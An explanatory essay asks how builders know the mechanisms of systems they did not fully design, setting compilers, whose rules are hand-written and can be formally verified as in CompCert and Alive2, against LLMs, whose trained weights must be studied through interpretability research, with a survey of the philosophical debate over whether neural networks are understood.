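# How builders can know the mechanisms of systems they do not fully understand: compilers and large language models

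## What the builder writes and what the machine works out

Engineers wrote every rule that a compiler follows. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, they wrote a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, and those numbers determine the model's answers. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott says he does not know exactly how a toaster oven works but assumes that someone does. That assumption is reasonable for most other things people make, but it partly fails for LLMs.

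### A rule that a person wrote

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text programmers write, into machine code, the instructions a processor can execute. It also replaces slow instructions with faster ones that give the same result. A standard example is replacing multiplication by 8 with a shift, which moves every digit of a number to the left. Computers hold whole numbers in binary, where each place is worth twice the place to its right, so a shift of three places multiplies the number by 2 × 2 × 2. The number 5 is 101 in binary, and shifting it three places gives 101000, which is 40. The developer erifan (2025) explains in *RFR*, a request for review on the mailing list of OpenJDK (the open-source version of Java), that on most processors shifts and additions generally finish sooner than multiplications, and the processor can complete more of them in a given time.

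Anyone can look up the rule that CompCert, a compiler for the C language, uses for multiplication by a constant. It is a short function in the source file *Library SelectOp*. The function lists the positions of the 1s in the constant's binary form, counting from zero on the right. If there is a single 1, at position *i*, the function returns a shift by *i* places. For 8, which is 1000 in binary, it returns a shift by three places. If there are two 1s, the function returns the sum of two shifts. For 10, which is 1010, the sum is the number being multiplied shifted by one place plus the same number shifted by three. Constants with more 1s get the ordinary multiply instruction.

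This function therefore produces a multiply instruction for 7, which is 111 in binary. OpenJDK has an extra pattern for constants that are one less than a power of two, so it can replace 7 times *x* with 8 times *x* minus *x*, which takes a shift and a subtraction. Anyone who wonders why the two compilers treat 7 differently can find the answer in a few minutes by reading both rules.

### Numbers that nobody chose

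An LLM is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units are neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations change with every input. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. From these lists, the network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

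People decide four things. They design the architecture, meaning how many neurons there are and how they connect. They choose the data. They write the training objective, which for the main phase of training is to predict the next token. And they write the update rule that changes the weights. The usual score for a prediction is

L = −log p

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the network, given the first five words, puts a probability of 0.20 on "mat". The score is then about 1.61, and at 0.25 it would be about 1.39, lower being better. For each weight, the update rule works out how L would change if the weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

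w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η (eta) sets the size of the step. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the weights start out random, because researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, and that the model repeats the prediction task trillions of times. Trott describes how developers then train the model further to follow instructions, take account of human feedback and work through hard problems step by step. This later training uses different data and scores, but it also works by changing the weights.

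Nothing on that list is a method for multiplying by 8. A current LLM asked "what is 8 times 57?" will very probably print 456, though nobody wrote code telling it how. It might have stored parts of the multiplication table, or it might do something resembling a shift, or something nobody has a name for. At a talk in May 2023, the host asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether ChatGPT had ever surprised him even though he had built it. According to a transcript that VentureBeat quoted, he replied that "what we build is a process which builds the thing". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

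### Where the gap lies

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that we have to understand an information-processing machine at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register. These levels help to identify what is missing.

The top level is the task, which covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the machine represents numbers. A register might use decimal digits, add from the right and carry whenever a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the implementation, the physical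 wheels or wires. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm with a quite different implementation.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. One task allows many algorithms, and which of them is convenient depends on the representation. Decimal digits make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary digits do the reverse. For the same reason, the shift rule would be no use to a machine that stored its numbers in decimal. So a person can know both the task and the hardware and still be wrong about the algorithm. In 1976, for example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain uses a different one, and they proposed a second algorithm in 1979 without changing their account of the task.

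The two systems compare as follows.

| Level | Compiler | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Turn source code into machine code that behaves the same way. People state this. | Predict the next token, then meet the goals of later training. People state this. |
| Algorithm | Rules such as "multiply by 8 becomes shift by three". People write these. | Whatever procedure the trained weights carry out. Nobody writes this. |
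| Implementation | Instructions running on a processor. People can read these. | Arithmetic on weights and activations. People can read these. |

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places LLMs in much the same way. People define the objective explicitly, it says, whereas the algorithms and representations are "not pre-defined" and emerge in training. The large gap is in the middle row, but the top row is also a bit less tidy than it looks in the table. The objective determines what training rewards, yet an LLM also learns to do much that nobody set as a target. Trott's examples are sensitivity to grammar and to what a character in a story does or does not know.

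The word "algorithm" can hide the difference between what the builder writes and what the machine works out, because training is also an algorithm. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied Marr's levels to a system that learned to play Atari games. They put the goal of maximising reward at the top, the learning method in the middle, and the network's architecture and other software choices at the bottom. People wrote everything at these three levels, so on this placement nothing is missing. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, reply that this describes how the network learns but leaves open what it has learned. Without a method for interpreting the trained network, one can only say that its representations are its lists of numbers and its algorithm is the forward pass (the whole run of arithmetic from input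 to output). That is correct, but it is equally correct of a network with the same architecture and random weights, which produces gibberish. An account of the trained network's algorithm would have to describe what distinguishes the two.

Engineers at a company that builds a language model can read every weight and record every activation, but they have difficulty saying what these numbers do. Quanta Magazine compares their access to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, and adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". Many companies keep their weights private, so outsiders can study only the behaviour of those models. Researchers with access can also change a weight or an activation and watch what happens to the output, which neuroscientists can rarely do so precisely. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told the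 magazine that the builders are like gardeners, who can plant, water and weed a tomato without knowing how a tomato plant works. Trott has mixed feelings about such metaphors because they convey that the makers lack knowledge, but not which knowledge they lack.

The builders of an LLM lack knowledge of its mechanism, meaning its parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce its behaviour. People can read a compiler's mechanism off its design, but they have to infer an LLM's mechanism from evidence. Any statement about an LLM's mechanism is therefore a mechanism hypothesis, which may be false even when the person making it built the LLM. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that forms and tests these hypotheses.

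### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Someone who complains that nobody understands LLMs may mean that nobody can predict what they will do, control them, have good grounds for trusting them, or explain how they produce their output. Sharkey and colleagues deliberately combine several of these meanings by defining understanding of a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control. This definition makes sense as the aim of a research programme, but it is less helpful for judging what a builder knows, because a builder can have one of the four kinds of understanding without the others.

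Researchers can correctly predict how an LLM will behave without knowing what algorithm it uses. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training objective alone that LLMs should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested this on several models, including GPT-4, a 2023 system that newer ones have since overtaken. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues' reasoning correctly predicted this kind of effect, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counted.

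An engineer who has read every rule in a compiler can explain any line of its output, but may still need to run the compiler to find out what it will produce from a long program, because the result of one rule becomes the input to another.

Developers can also control a model without being able to explain it, as when they use human feedback to make it more helpful without identifying which weights are responsible. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers may have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, yet sometimes manage to alter its knowledge of that concept by editing another. Even a precise edit that works is therefore weak evidence about where the knowledge was. Trust differs from both control and explanation because it is a judgement about whether to rely on something. It can rest on a track record, on tests or, as with the toaster oven, on the belief that somebody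 else has the explanation.

### Parts, procedure and origin

Explaining a system means saying what its parts are, what procedure they carry out, and why it came to have that procedure. For the shift rule, all three answers are short. The part is a named function, the procedure is the function's text, and the rule exists because a programmer wanted faster code.

For an LLM, even what counts as a part is uncertain. The architecture provides candidates, such as neurons and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues conclude from past attempts that networks do not divide naturally along those lines. They therefore treat finding a good division as a separate step, before describing what each part does and testing that description.

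A list of a network's parts would not yet explain its procedure. Davies and Khakzar separate the study of what a network represents from the study of what operations it performs on those representations. A researcher could show that some set of activations carries the parts of speech in a sentence without knowing what the network does with them. Few people might guess the operations, either. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. A person might do this with ordinary carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

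Even then, the question of why training produced these abilities would remain. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that engineers train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes. To their surprise, it can also drive. The engineers might trace every cog involved in steering and still not know why training on fumes led to driving. Researchers have hypotheses about why training LLMs to predict text produces other abilities, but no settled account of which abilities to expect.

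### Five views and four disputes

People disagree about what entitles a builder to make claims about a system's mechanism. Some hold that whoever builds a system already knows how it works. Compiler verification has a stricter standard, which bases understanding on a specification (an independent statement of what the system must do) and a proof that the system meets it. Others hold that understanding is a theory in the builder's head. Many interpretability researchers think a trained network must be studied like a natural object, through observation and experiment. Still others argue that people can have good reason to trust a system without knowing its mechanism.

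These views conflict on four questions. The first is whether a trained network has one mechanism to find or many that fit the evidence equally well. The second is whether the available methods would reveal that a claim about a mechanism was false. The third is how far people can rely on a published claim, and a test case is the neuron for cats and cars, whose description researchers revised after six years. The fourth is how much of a system somebody must explain before they can say that they understand it.

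## The view that whoever builds a system knows how it works

The programmers who wrote CompCert's rule for multiplication know without investigating why the compiler turns a multiplication by 8 into a shift, because they designed it to do so. Philosophers call this maker's knowledge and have argued for centuries about how far it extends. In May 2026, three researchers at Radboud University similarly claimed that people already know how neural networks work because people designed and built them.

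### Knowing by making

Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, published the best-known statement of the idea in 1710. He claimed that the Latin words for the true (*verum*) and for what someone has made (*factum*) were interchangeable. From this he drew the principle that "The true and the made are convertible", as the encyclopedia article *Vico, Giambattista (1668–1744)* translates it. Vico's etymologies are mostly unreliable, but he also argued from causes. Descartes had tried to defeat the sceptic with "I think, therefore I am". Vico answered that sceptics know they exist but don't know what causes their ideas, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)* explains. In his view, people know the causes of what they make, so they can know the truth about laws and institutions, but only God, who made nature, can know nature in this way.

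Thomas Hobbes had argued similarly in 1656, in the dedication of his *Six Lessons to the Professors of Mathematics*. In a passage quoted in Gauthier's *Hobbes on Demonstration and Construction*, he wrote that an art allows proof if "the construction of the subject whereof is in the power of the artist himself", who then only has to deduce the consequences of what he did. Geometry meets this test because we draw its figures ourselves. Someone who draws a circle by swinging a taut cord round a peg can say why every point on it is equally far from the centre, because the cord stayed the same length. With natural bodies, Hobbes wrote, "we know not the construction but seek it from the effects". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’ Philosophy of Science* explains that he therefore thought we could know only their possible causes. On this view, even a microscope would not reveal the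 actual causes, because it would show smaller motions but never one motion causing another.

Both arguments base knowledge on the causes that the maker supplied. By Hobbes's test, the developers of an LLM know its design and training, but it is much less clear that they know what the trained weights do. The developers arguably constructed the weights too, since their own program made every update. A log of the updates would show why a weight ended up at 0.37 and not 0.36, but the developers could not deduce from it what the weight contributes to an answer about multiplication, the way anyone can deduce the circle's property from the cord.

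Vico's account of history also makes the principle weaker than it sounds. He thought legislators passed whatever laws they found useful at the time and unknowingly carried out the plans of divine providence. Someone had to study the historical facts to find the pattern. So building a thing may make knowledge of it possible without providing that knowledge. Luciano Floridi's *A defence of constructionism* (2011), a modern defence of the tradition, argues that people know something when they can build it and also "plug the obtained information into the correct network of relations" that account for it.

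### The case that people already understand neural networks

Mysterianism is the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply this idea to machines that engineers built. They argue that we know a neural network's structure because we designed it, and that we also know its purpose and the mathematical function we asked it to approximate, which maps each input to its target output.

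Guest and colleagues respond to those who might object that a network is too large for this to be enough. They say that an artificial neuron does basically the same mathematics as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that experts understand, and ask what is different about hundreds or thousands of units if we understand one. The programmer Alon Zakai quotes this argument in his June 2026 reply to the preprint on his blog, kripken. Elsewhere, Guest and colleagues describe networks as "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations.

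Another objection is that networks surprise their makers. Guest and colleagues reply that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways that people cannot predict or control. One of their examples is the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start soon grow large. Physicists know its equations, and nobody takes its unpredictability to mean that they don't understand it.

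In the preprint, Guest and colleagues admit one gap, "the data compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model". They compare a network to a database, which holds facts about the world without understanding them. They say that if a library scans its documents and adds a search language, the interesting thing to understand is still what the documents contain.

They also offer an error theory, an explanation of why so many people believe something false. They argue that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these discussions, and that people use the word in a story that sells AI by making it seem mysterious. The commercial motive is plausible, and Zakai grants that a chief executive might say "we don't understand LLMs" to push up a company's value. But having a motive to say something doesn't make it false, and many scientists say it too. The pendulum argument works against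 anyone who infers from surprise alone that nobody understands a system, but there may be other reasons to think so.

### A program that looks three moves ahead

Zakai agrees that we know everything on the preprint's list. In terms of Marr's levels, he says, the list covers the task and the implementation but leaves out the algorithm. His example is an older kind of chess program, which people wrote line by line. We could know that it plays chess and have the computer in front of us, but still not know whether it looks up stored positions or calculates ahead and scores the results, perhaps counting 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook.

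Suppose a player has bet money on beating a chess program. If the program calculates only three moves ahead, the player can prepare a threat that takes four moves, and the program won't detect it in time. If it relies entirely on stored positions, a few odd moves will lead to a position it hasn't stored. The player couldn't choose between these plans knowing only that the program plays chess and runs on a processor.

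A programmer who types a search depth into a chess program knows how many moves ahead it looks, so the view is right in this case. When developers train a neural network on chess games, they don't tell it whether to memorise or calculate, or how many moves to look ahead. To find out what it does, they have to test its play or experiment on its insides. Gyges remarks in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people normally reverse engineer other people's products, because the makers won't tell them how they made them. With neural networks, Gyges writes, "We are reverse engineering things we have made."

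Guest and colleagues don't count this as ordinary ignorance, because they hold that laws connecting Marr's levels are "impossible in principle", for machines and for brains. In a passage that Zakai quotes in a footnote, they connect the levels with a puzzle from the philosopher Leibniz, who argued that anyone who looks inside a thinking thing will find physical parts but never a thought. Zakai agrees that nobody will find feelings by inspecting a network's arithmetic. But one can measure search depth in a program or a human player without settling how thought relates to matter.

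### One unit and many

It would be too quick to answer the argument from logistic regression by saying that nobody chose a network's weights. Nobody chooses the weights in a logistic regression either, since a computer fits them to data. With two inputs, the method calculates a probability *p* as follows:

p = f(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

This neuron's function *f* maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a bank uses it to estimate the chance *p* that a borrower will default, where *x*₁ is the number of payments the borrower has missed and the fitted value of *w*₁ is 0.7. The odds of default, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^z, so each extra missed payment multiplies them by e^0.7, or about 2, whatever the other input is. The meaning of 0.7 is therefore easy to state, even though nobody chose that value.

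The same simplicity limits what one unit can do. Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. A hallway light with a switch at each end behaves like this. Let us count a unit's answer as 1 if *p* is above one half, which happens when *z* is above zero, and as 0 if *z* is below zero. The unit would then have to meet four conditions:

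- For inputs 0 and 0, b < 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0, w₁ + b > 0.
- For inputs 0 and 1, w₂ + b > 0.
- For inputs 1 and 1, w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No numbers satisfy both, so no amount of training can make a single unit compute exclusive-or. In a single unit, an input always pushes the result in the same direction, but exclusive-or requires that turning on *x*₁ raise the answer when *x*₂ is off and lower it when *x*₂ is on.

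Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe the thought that led from single units to networks: if one device can do something simple, perhaps many of them wired together can compute more complicated functions. For exclusive-or, three are enough. Two of them form a hidden layer, which stands between the inputs and the final unit. Towson University's *Intro to Neural Networks* explains that each hidden unit still gives the output of a logistic regression, but the next layer takes those outputs as its input in place of the original data. These weights work:

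h₁ = f(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)

h₂ = f(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)

y = f(20h₁ − 20h₂ − 10)

Rounded to whole numbers, the results are:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden unit *h*₁ detects that at least one input is on, and *h*₂ detects that both are. The final unit then answers "at least one, but not both". Call this network A. Network B has the same layout but different weights:

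h₁ = f(20x₁ − 20x₂ − 10)

h₂ = f(20x₂ − 20x₁ − 10)

y = f(20h₁ + 20h₂ − 10)

In B, *h*₁ detects "the first but not the second", *h*₂ detects "the second but not the first", and the final unit checks whether either is true. B gives the same four answers as A by a different procedure. Someone who knew only the task, the layout and the rule for a single unit could not tell which procedure a given network followed. The difference also matters when the inputs are not 0 or 1. If both inputs are 0.5, A outputs almost exactly 1 and B outputs almost exactly 0.

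Guest and colleagues could fairly reply that the weights and the rule for one unit together determine everything a network does, and that anyone who knows the rule can work out what the nine numbers in each of these networks do in a few minutes. This is true, and it is probably the best point in favor of their argument. But somebody still has to work out the procedure from the rule and the weights, and for an LLM with billions of weights, nobody has done this except in small part. The bank's 0.7 was easy to interpret because it applied to missed payments. Most weights in a large network apply to the outputs of other units, so interpreting them means first finding out what those units do.

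There is little disagreement about what a single unit does. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) says that a neuron "does nothing surprising or mysterious", and notes that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that connected model neurons could perform all logical functions. Zakai adds that a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function, and that a large enough network running in a loop can carry out any algorithm, neither of which a single unit can do. This is a good answer to the claim that networks can provide only correlations, because it shows that a network made of regressions isn't limited to what one regression can do.

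A large enough neural network can run any algorithm, but this doesn't show what any particular network does. A laptop with enough memory can also run any algorithm, and that doesn't make its programs obscure to the people who wrote them. Zakai notes that a given network may be too small, and that nobody knows whether training searches the whole range of possible algorithms. He allows that LLMs might do nothing but statistics, but treats this as one hypothesis among others. Gyges accepts that an LLM is a bundle of statistics about words, but thinks we learn little from this, just as we learn almost nothing about a particular river from knowing that rivers are water.

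### Whether the gap is only in the data

Guest and colleagues argue that what we don't know lies in the stored data. Zakai admits that he struggles to follow this view, but argues that it leads back to algorithms anyway. An LLM is much smaller than the text it trained on, so it has to compress that text, and there are many ways to compress. He quotes the writer Ted Chiang, who imagined a file containing a million worked examples of arithmetic. The best way to shrink the file would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could also do sums that were never in the file.

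A chess network might, for example, score positions only by adding up the values of the pieces. This would compress the training games heavily, since any two boards with the same pieces would get the same score wherever the pieces stood. The network could also use this procedure to score boards that weren't in the training games. The games alone don't determine which procedure training will produce, and Zakai points out that larger networks trained on the same games often play better.

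He also answers the library comparison. People wrote the search language that a library uses, so they understand it separately from the documents. He compares a trained network instead to a hypothetical chess database that looks up stored positions but, when it has no match, runs a hidden search of every possible move to a depth of two. Users would see only the answer, so they couldn't tell whether it came from a stored game or from the search, or how deep the search went. The developers of a trained network are in the same position as those users.

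Guest and colleagues' list of what we know and don't know is incomplete unless "the data stored in the model" includes how the network uses that data on new inputs. If it does, they accept that the gap exists but give it a different name.

### What remains once the word is settled

Much of the dispute is about the word "understand", as Zakai says. He accepts the preprint's definition as valid but says scientists also use the word in other valid ways. People understand LLMs in the sense that they know the systems' purpose, their structure and the rules their parts obey, but for most answers, people can't say what procedure produced them. Zakai compares this with statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. Physicists who already understood how two billiard balls collide still learned something new when they worked out how huge numbers of colliding particles behave.

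If both sides stopped using the word, they would still have to answer a factual question about what procedure this network follows and what it will do with inputs unlike those it trained on. Networks A and B show that the question can have a definite answer that nobody could get from the design. The double pendulum is not a close parallel, because forecasts of its motion fail when nobody can measure its starting position exactly, whereas a network's weights are exact. Anyone who has the weights can find out the network's output by running it, but this doesn't give them an account of the procedure beyond the run itself.

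Guest and colleagues object to calling these systems mysterious, perhaps partly because some people infer from "we don't know how these systems work" that they might be conscious. Zakai thinks the premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, so one can reject the conclusion without claiming to know the algorithms.

Word choice can still affect which research people think is worth doing. Trott submitted a manuscript on how transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, use context to work out what a word means. The other reviewers liked the paper, but one objected that the research was unnecessary because the field already knew, more or less, how these models work. That reviewer was right in the preprint's sense of "know", but knowledge in that sense didn't explain how a transformer determines whether "bank" means a river bank or a place that lends money.

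## Compilers: the view that understanding rests on specification and proof

A programmer who writes a rule into a compiler knows what the rule is and why it is there, but can still be wrong about what it does. People who verify compilers therefore want a proof that the rules meet a specification. They justify a claim about a compiler's mechanism by deriving it from the text of the rules and exact definitions of the languages involved.

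### A rule that fails for −7

Shifting a binary number three places to the right drops its last three digits, which divides the number by 8 and throws away the remainder. The number 43 is 101011 in binary, and the shift leaves 101, which is 5. A compiler writer who already replaces multiplication by 8 with a left shift might therefore add this rule, where >> stands for a right shift:

x / 8 → x >> 3

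The rule is correct for unsigned integers, which are never negative, but it can give the wrong answer for negative signed integers. In eight bits, processors store −7 as 11111001. The arithmetic shift, which is the right shift for signed numbers, fills the gap on the left with copies of the leftmost digit and produces 11111111, or −1. But integer division in C drops the fraction, so −7 / 8 gives 0.

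A person could test the rule on 16, 43 and −8 without finding the error. Someone who tries to prove the rule will find it without having to think of −7 first. Any whole number x can be written as 8q + r, where q is a whole number and r is between 0 and 7. The arithmetic shift always returns q. C's division also returns q if x is zero or positive, or if r is 0. In the remaining case, x is negative and r is at least 1, so C rounds up towards zero and returns q + 1. The proof fails here because it would require q to equal q + 1.

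The failed step also shows that the shift gives the wrong result for every negative number that isn't a multiple of 8. These numbers make up 112 of the 256 eight-bit values. For −7, q is −1 and r is 1, so the shift returns −1 where C requires 0. The usual fix is to add 7 to negative numbers before shifting. If r is 0, adding 7 doesn't reach the next multiple of 8, so the result is still q. Otherwise it does, and the result is q + 1. The proof now holds in every case and shows why the 7 is needed.

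### What a compiler has to preserve

A proof about one rule has to fit into a claim about whole programs. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, calls this claim semantic preservation. He starts from what an outside observer could notice about a running program. It may stop, run forever or "go wrong" by doing something that the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and it may perform input and output along the way. If S is the source program and B is one such behaviour, then S ⇓ B means that S can execute with behaviour B. For the compiled program C, the compiler has to guarantee this:

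S safe ⟹ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ⟹ means "implies". So if the source program can't go wrong, the compiled program does only what the source program allows.

The formula allows some differences between the two programs' behaviours. C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of some expressions, so a compiler may choose one. It may also remove a division by zero if nothing uses the result, which makes the compiled program better behaved than its source. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr check compilers for refinement rather than equivalence because compilers often change what code means in ways the language permits.

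The condition "S safe" excludes programs whose behavior C leaves undefined, such as a program that adds 1 to the largest signed integer. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that Intel's compiler and the open-source compilers GCC and LLVM all treated x + 1 > x as always true, although they also calculated the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. This inconsistency isn't a bug under the formula, though a programmer might call it one.

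Leroy calls a compiler verified if it comes with a formal proof that, for every source program, it either reports an error or produces code that preserves the program's behaviour. He notes that a compiler that rejected every program would meet this definition, so people still have to find out by ordinary testing whether a verified compiler is useful. Nobody could state this guarantee for an LLM that answers questions, because there is no source program whose meaning determines which answers the LLM may give.

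### What the proof of CompCert covers

CompCert translates a large subset of C into assembly code, a readable form of machine code. The 2009 version did this for the PowerPC processor in 14 passes, with 8 intermediate languages between them. Leroy gave each language an exact mathematical definition and proved separately that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, a property called semantic preservation. Running two such passes in sequence also preserves behaviour, so the separate proofs together prove semantic preservation for the whole chain.

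He wrote the proofs in Coq, a proof assistant. People supply the steps of a proof, and a small program at Coq's core checks every one. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. Of those lines, 14% are the compiler itself, 10% define the languages, and 76% are proof.

A proof can also explain why a mechanism works. Programs can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the slots that hold the numbers it is working on. One of CompCert's passes decides which variables share a register. To prove this pass correct, Leroy had to say how the registers of the compiled program correspond to the variables of the source program at each step. His condition is that every live variable, meaning one whose current value the program may still read, has the same value as its register. Requiring this of all variables would rule out nearly all sharing, since two variables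 usually have different values. With Leroy's condition, the rest of the proof was routine, and the textbook rules for sharing registers turned out to be just strict enough to keep the condition true.

The code that picks the registers has not been proved correct. A small verified checker inspects the register assignment and stops the compilation if two variables that are live at the same time share a register.

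At the end, Leroy lists what people still have to trust:

- the mathematical definitions of the source language and of PowerPC assembly code
- the parser, assembler and linker, which had no proofs
- the software that turned his Coq text into a compiler people could run
- Coq itself

He worries least about Coq and most about the definitions, because only expert review and testing can show that a mathematical definition agrees with a standard written in English and with what programmers expect. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the places where an error could still produce wrong code. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) identifies one of them as the unproved code that expands certain instructions, such as those for copying memory. Engineers nevertheless use CompCert in TELEPERM XS, a control platform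 for nuclear safety. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) explains that they strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

Over three years, Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. Nobody knew the right output in advance, but if one compiler's output differed from the rest, it was probably wrong. The comparison works only if the C standard allows a single result for each program, so Csmith's programs had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and their output could not depend on any of 52 other points where the standard permits more than one behaviour.

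Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. GCC's own test suite ran 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 random programs raised this only to 75.58%. Running a line in a test is therefore weak evidence that the line is correct.

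The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the condition that decides whether a rule may apply. LLVM had a rule that shortens "x equals c₁ or x is less than c₂" to "x is less than c₂", which is correct only if c₁ is less than c₂. LLVM's check compared the two constants as unsigned numbers, so it accepted c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −3, because the bits that represent −3 stand for a number above four billion when read as unsigned. The resulting code was wrong for exactly one input, x = 0. There was a good reason for having the rule, but as with division by 8, somebody had overlooked signs. This mistake was harder to find, because a tester who picked values of x at random would almost never pick 0.

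CompCert produced wrong code too. Six bugs were in the unproved part of its front end. One made −1 <= (1 && x) evaluate to 0, where C requires a signed comparison and therefore 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's definition of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44432, but the real instruction has only 16 bits for the offset, so it can't go below −32768. The definition left out this limit, so the proof was about a processor slightly more capable than the real one. The assembler caught the error, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would. Both groups fell under the first two items on Leroy's list.

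The middle part of a compiler does most of the optimising, and 49 of the 79 GCC bugs were there. In CompCert, this part has been proved correct, and Yang and colleagues found no bugs in it. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent on testing, they could find no wrong-code errors anywhere in CompCert's development version. CompCert optimises less than GCC and so has fewer chances to go wrong, which probably explains some of the difference. But Yang and colleagues also found that TCC, a simple compiler that hardly optimises, was much buggier than GCC and LLVM, so simplicity alone doesn't seem to keep a compiler correct.

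### Checking each compilation

LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++, which is too much for anyone to prove correct at present. Translation validation is a weaker method that checks the compiler's output each time it runs. A separate program, the validator, takes the code before and after a change and tries to prove that the new code refines the old. If it succeeds, the new code is correct even if the compiler produced it by luck, so people can use this method without knowing the compiler's rules.

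*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator for LLVM's intermediate representation, the language in which LLVM does much of its optimising. Alive2 turns the original and optimised versions of a function into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For the faulty division rule, the formula would state that x / 8 and x >> 3 differ, and the solver would return a value such as −7. If no such value exists, Alive2 reports that the change is correct. It follows loops only for a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss an error that appears in a later one.

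LLVM seldom fails its own unit tests, but Lopes and colleagues found and reported 47 new bugs by running Alive2 on those tests. Alive2 also caught 29 of 36 bugs that other people had already reported. Larger programs were harder to check. When they compiled the database software SQLite, LLVM's changes produced about 12,200 before-and-after pairs of functions. Alive2 proved 2,314 pairs correct, flagged 38 as wrong and left nearly all the others undecided, mostly because they used features it didn't support.

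The project also uncovered a gap in what LLVM's developers knew about their own language. A "poison" value marks an undefined result, and the English specification was vague about how an instruction that chooses between two values should handle one. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible answers. Different parts of the compiler relied on different answers, so it compiled some real programs incorrectly. The developers may have had a sound reason for each rule, but the rules failed in combination because the developers had different specifications in mind.

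Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, extended the method to the part of LLVM that generates code for 64-bit ARM processors, which most phones use. They found 45 new miscompilations, cases where the compiler produces wrong code. In one, LLVM turned an instruction that replaces one item in a list of 16 bytes into a direct write to memory. If the program gave a position above 15, the write would overwrite unrelated data. The repaired code keeps only the last four bits of the position, so the position can't exceed 15.

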